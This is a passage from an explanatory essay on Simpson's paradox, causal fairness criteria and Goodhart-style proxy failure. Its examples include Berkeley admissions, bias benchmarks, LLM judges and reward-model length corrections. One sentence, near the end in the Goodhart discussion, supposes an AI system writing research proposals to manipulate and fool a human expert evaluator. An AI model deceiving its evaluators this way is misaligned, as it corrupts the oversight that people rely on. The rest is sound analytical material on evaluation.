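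| Parity within departments | Equal rates in each department | Roughly, with exceptions such as department A | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance for each applicant if their sex had been different | No | No |
| Path-specific fairness | The same chance if sex had been different along the unfair paths only | Depends on which paths are unfair | Someone must decide |

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced the third criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision meets it if the same person would have had the same chance of admission had their sex been different, allowing everything that sex influences to change too. A woman who applied to English might, as a man, have applied to engineering and had a better chance. Bhadane and colleagues proved that, in their diagrams of the Berkeley case, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The gap in the pooled rates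 is therefore enough to show that Berkeley's decisions were not counterfactually fair.

In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues propose a path-specific version for cases like Berkeley. If only the direct path counts as unfair and there is no hidden cause, testing this version means testing for parity within departments. If there may be a hidden cause, it means testing the inequalities above, and the result is again inconclusive.

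Other path-specific methods use the average direct effect, which can miss opposite biases. One such average compares women's actual admission rate with the rate they would have had if they had applied to the same departments but been admitted at men's rates. Across the six departments, both figures are about 30%, so the average effect is close to zero, even though department A favoured women by 20 points and departments C and E favoured men.

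The data cannot show whether the path from gender to admission through choice of department is fair. Kusner and colleagues accept it on the grounds that "free-will overrides" the cultural conditions behind women's choices. A year later, the same four authors were more cautious in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), calling this "a judgement call" and noting that applicants had no control over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of role models.

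These positions are compatible if one concerns the committees and the other society. A committee can treat its applicants fairly even though their earlier opportunities were unequal. The distinction also affects the remedy. If Berkeley had required equal overall admission rates for men and women while leaving applications and places unchanged, some departments would have had to favour women over equally qualified men. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity often requires such treatment, which the law sometimes forbids. Bickel and colleagues instead suggested that universities press schools to prepare girls and boys equally for all fields.

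Any mediator requires the same judgment. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of an employer whose decisions depend on candidates' home addresses and records of community service, both of which are related to political belief. They consider community service a legitimate reason for a difference in hiring and call it an "explaining variable", but consider address illegitimate and call it a "proxy variable". Writers on fairness often use "proxy" this way, for a variable that carries information about a protected attribute such as race or sex, rather than for a measurable stand-in for a goal.

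### People missing from the data

The Berkeley data include only people who applied. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that such selection undermines fairness criteria based on counterfactuals. The usual models rely on the assumption that if the men in a dataset had been women, they would on average look like the women in it. That would be reasonable if sex had been assigned at random within the dataset, as in a randomised trial. But if sex and qualifications both influence who applies, then applying is a collider, and the assumption will generally fail.

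Fawkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with applicants to law school. Many men who went to college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare. In another example, an applicant has a disability that halves the time they can study, but their grades are still good enough to apply. Without the disability, they would probably have been an exceptional candidate, yet the usual models would compare them with an average applicant who has no disability. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor built to be counterfactually fair under such a model will satisfy demographic parity in the selected data, but they argue that this is the only guarantee if the model is wrong.

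Path-specific methods have the same weakness, because they usually need similar assumptions to estimate the effect along each path. Selection also matters for the simpler comparison within departments. If all but the strongest women were discouraged from applying to Berkeley, the female applicants would have been better qualified than the men, and equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues did not model selection, but they point out that allowing for it would only add possible explanations, so the verdict would remain undecidable.

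### Hidden harm in language models

A pooled score can also hide harm to some groups even when no reversal occurs. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models, released in 2023 and 2024, to show less gender bias. They then used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, to test whether the training had affected bias on other attributes, such as age, religion and disability. Half of the questions give too little information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. The other half give enough context to determine which person is the correct answer.

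Pooled accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell in all three, by 11.0 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 14.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability. Paraschou and colleagues link these results to Simpson's paradox. The detailed figures for Llama on physical appearance do not support this:

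| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 57.6% | 43.3% | −14.3 |
| Clear | 68.0% | 88.2% | +20.3 |
| All | 62.8% | 65.7% | +3.0 |

Accuracy on the ambiguous and clear questions changed in opposite directions, and the larger change determined whether overall accuracy rose or fell. Because the changes were opposite, this is masking, as in Bickel and colleagues' example of two departments with opposite biases, and not a reversal. A reversal was practically impossible because the benchmark has equal numbers of each kind of question and the models answered nearly all of them both before and after training.

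The fall in accuracy is still a problem, because it means Llama more often picked a person when it had no basis for doing so. The fall alone does not show that the model relied more on stereotypes, because picking either person counts as a wrong answer. The size of the pooled gain depends on the benchmark's even split between ambiguous and unambiguous questions. With the same changes in accuracy on each kind, Llama's pooled accuracy on physical appearance would have fallen if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous.

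## Why does a proxy that agreed with its goal stop doing so in an AI system?

A proxy can stop tracking its goal when people use it in a new setting, select by it or act on it. The cause is sometimes the mix of cases, as in Simpson's paradox, and sometimes random error or deliberate gaming.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer correctly but cannot check every answer, so it uses length as a proxy for correctness. It tests the proxy on 500 answers:

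| | Long answers correct | Short answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All questions | 170 of 250 (68%) | 105 of 250 (42%) |

Long answers score 26 points higher than short ones overall but 10 points lower on each type of question. The chatbot gives long answers mostly to routine questions, which it usually gets right, so a long answer is mainly a sign that the question was routine.

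If the company only wants to guess which of these answers are correct, and does not know the question types, length is a good guide. But telling the chatbot to write longer answers could make it less accurate. If question type is the only confounder, the adjustment formula shows that making every answer long would lower accuracy from 55% to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, while making every answer short would raise it to 60%.

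### Using the proxy in a new context

Now suppose a new version of the chatbot writes long answers to half of the questions of each type, and the success rates in the four cells stay the same. Overall, long answers are then correct 50% of the time and short ones 60%, so the pooled association has changed sign. Changing only the mix of questions has less effect in this example. If the chatbot writes the same share of long answers for each type as before, long answers keep the higher overall success rate until about 95% of the questions are of one type.

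Scores on real benchmarks also depend on the mix of subject areas in the questions. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) removed questions from over-represented areas in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Total scores barely changed on benchmarks where models had performed evenly across areas, but changed substantially on others, including the medical benchmark PubMedQA.

The context can also shift when someone checks a score by comparing whole models and then uses it to compare single answers. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three AI judges score the answers of 32 language models to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a correlation of 0.99. On single answers from the same model, their scores correlated at only 0.72. (The first figure compares ranks and the second compares scores, so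 the size of the gap is approximate.)

Model averages are easier to agree on because averaging over 100 answers cancels much of the error in each score, and because the models differed greatly in quality, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Someone choosing between two answers to one prompt has neither advantage, particularly if both come from the same model.

Agreement between judges is only a proxy for accuracy, because judges can agree when they share the same habits. Two of the judges gave 9.9 and 9.3 to a business plan for a tutoring company in China and praised its presentation, although a 2021 policy had banned such companies. The correlation between judges fell to about 0.24 when each wrote its own scoring criteria, and rose to about 0.62 when they were all given the same five headings. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the usual agreement comes from the shared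 scoring scheme. However, judges who apply different criteria would disagree more in any case, and the experiment had no human ratings, so it cannot show which scores were more accurate.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts with reference scores for the same answers. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

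The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others, regardless of the source. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation also depends on the test set. It rose to 0.82 when Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

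This is the milder, amalgamation form of the paradox, since both correlations are positive. Part of the failure has a simpler cause, which is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two thirds of the pairs the same score. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare the answers directly raised the achieved improvement from 21% to 61%.

### Selecting by the proxy

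Selection can create an association that was not there before. In a set of 400 answers, with 100 in each combination of good or bad and polished or plain, half of the polished answers are good, and so are half of the plain ones. If a filter discards the 100 bad, plain answers, polish predicts lower quality among the remaining answers, because all the plain ones are good but still only half of the polished ones are.

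Survival is a collider here, because it depends on both quality and polish. The filter raised the share of good answers from 50% to 67%, as intended. But it would be a mistake to keep using polish as a sign of quality among the survivors, or to conclude from them that polishing makes answers worse. The example is not a strict Simpson's reversal, since the discarded group contains no polished answers to compare with plain ones.

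Selecting by a proxy can also work when choosing among answers to different questions but fail when choosing between answers to the same question. If the company with the chatbot publishes only the long answers, 68% of what it publishes will be correct, because 80% of those answers are to routine questions. But if it has a long and a short answer to every question and always picks the long one, it will be right 50% of the time, whereas picking at random would be right 55% of the time.

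Developers face the second kind of choice when they generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a program trained to score answers as people would, and many favour long answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

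Lamparth and colleagues then had each reward model choose among 64 answers per prompt and measured the correlation within prompts:

| Reward model | Score–length correlation within prompts, before | After | Win rate against the uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
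| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

On three of the four newer models, scores depended on length more strongly after the correction than before, but now favoured short answers. The effect on quality was small. The last column gives the length-adjusted share of comparisons won by answers chosen with the corrected scores. This share was significantly below 50% for two of the five models.

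The invented example shows how a correction can do this. Suppose a reward model scores every answer by its true chance of being correct, given its length and the type of question. Long answers score 26 points higher on average, so the correction subtracts 26 points from each. This removes the pooled gap, but within each type of question long answers now score 36 points lower than short ones, although their true chance of being correct is only 10 points lower.

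The direction of the error depends on the prompts. On school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five reward models favouring longer answers, and the four newer ones depended on length more than before. A different correction, which estimates the effect of length by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, did better. On the general instructions, it brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improved the chosen answers for four.

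### Acting on the proxy

A medical case shows how a correct prediction can become dangerous once someone acts on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that the hospital could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk.

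The pattern was real because the care given to asthma patients with pneumonia lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) explains that doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. The patients also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would therefore have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but nobody could inspect them for similar patterns, so the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and used a simpler model.

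This could be a Simpson's reversal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while the rates for other patients are 4% and 10%. If 90% of asthma patients receive intensive care but only 10% of other patients do, asthma patients die less often overall (7.4% against 9.4%), even though they die more often at each level of care.

Care is a mediator, like blood pressure in Pearl's example, but the hospital needs the group figures this time because it is deciding who gets the care. Even those figures would mislead if doctors gave intensive care to the sickest patients within each group. An insurer that expects care to continue as before can use the pooled figures. Caruana (2022) makes the same distinction in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that a later model that had learned the asthma pattern was good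 for health insurers but needed repair before it could guide treatment.

AI developers often act on a proxy through training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model to earn high scores from a reward model, minus a penalty for length. The heaviest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words) and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty did not lower trivia accuracy or raise confidence.

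Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty discouraged expressions of doubt, which make answers longer, and that the reward model already gave higher scores to confident answers. They did not directly test whether the training had come to rely more on confidence. Whatever the mechanism, a length penalty in training can change many aspects of how a model answers, whereas the calculation for the chatbot assumed that the company could change the length of answers and nothing else about how the chatbot produced them.

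### How this compares with Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that patterns seen in data tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". Goodhart's law now serves as a general name for proxies that fail when people rely on them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, which overlap with Simpson's paradox to different degrees:

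| Kind | How the proxy fails | Does it share the structure of Simpson's paradox? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | No |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the proxy relates to the goal differently | In part |
| Causal | Someone's action changes how the proxy and the goal are connected | Often |
| Adversarial | Others with their own aims exploit the proxy | No |

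Of the four kinds, the causal kind is the closest match. When the company makes every answer long, it sets the proxy directly but doesn't change the question type, which affects both length and correctness. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case in which someone selects by a proxy without noticing that a shared cause connects it to the goal. Once that cause is held fixed, the proxy and the goal are unrelated, which is Yule's form of the paradox. They don't count this case as causal, because nobody has intervened, and they compare it to the extremal kind. The structure of Simpson's paradox therefore doesn't correspond to any single one of the four kinds.

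Regressional failure needs no hidden groups or common cause. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. The highest-scoring answers will usually be good, but also lucky, so their quality will be lower than their scores suggest. How much this matters depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur:

- **Light tails.** If the errors follow a normal distribution, for example, very large ones are extremely rare. The likeliest way to get a very high score is then to combine high quality with some luck, and stricter selection keeps improving average quality, as long as quality itself has no upper limit.
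- **Heavy tails.** If very large errors are common enough, and sufficiently more common than equally large differences in quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Stricter selection helps at first, but average quality eventually falls back to what it would be with no selection at all.

Even in the second case, selecting by the score is useless on average but not harmful. A Simpson's reversal can make it harmful, as it did for the company that always picked the longer answer and did worse than chance.

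Treating errors as independent of quality is a strong assumption, because proxies can behave differently in different domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would be weak evidence of happiness in a world full of artificial faces. A human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be fooled by one that an AI system wrote to manipulate its readers.

When errors depend on quality, a proxy can fail even if its errors have light tails. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and these errors have twice the standard deviation of quality. As selection becomes stricter, these middling answers displace the excellent ones, and the average quality of the selected answers levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. *Murphy's Laws of AI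 Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a general condition for such drift: selection raises the share of hard cases whenever they tend to score higher than the rest.

Hidden groups matter in these examples, as they do in Simpson's paradox, but the proxy's relation to the goal differs between groups. This is extremal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. In the table of long and short answers, by contrast, long answers do ten points worse on both types of question, and the pooled figure misleads only because long and short answers have different mixes of question types.

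Adversarial failure is further removed from Simpson's paradox, because other people respond to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If the company paid outside writers for long answers, they might pad bad ones. Long answers would then become less reliable on every type of question, by an amount that reweighting the old figures could not have predicted.

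A rising score and falling quality are not enough to show which of these failures has occurred. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, call the four kinds "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for evidence of the mechanism in each case. Such evidence is fairly easy to get when the mechanism is a change in the mix of cases. If long answers start doing worse than short ones, the company can combine its old success rates for each type of question with the new numbers of long and short answers. If the result matches the new totals, the change in the mix is enough to explain the reversal. If it does not, the success rates have changed, and the company has to find out why.
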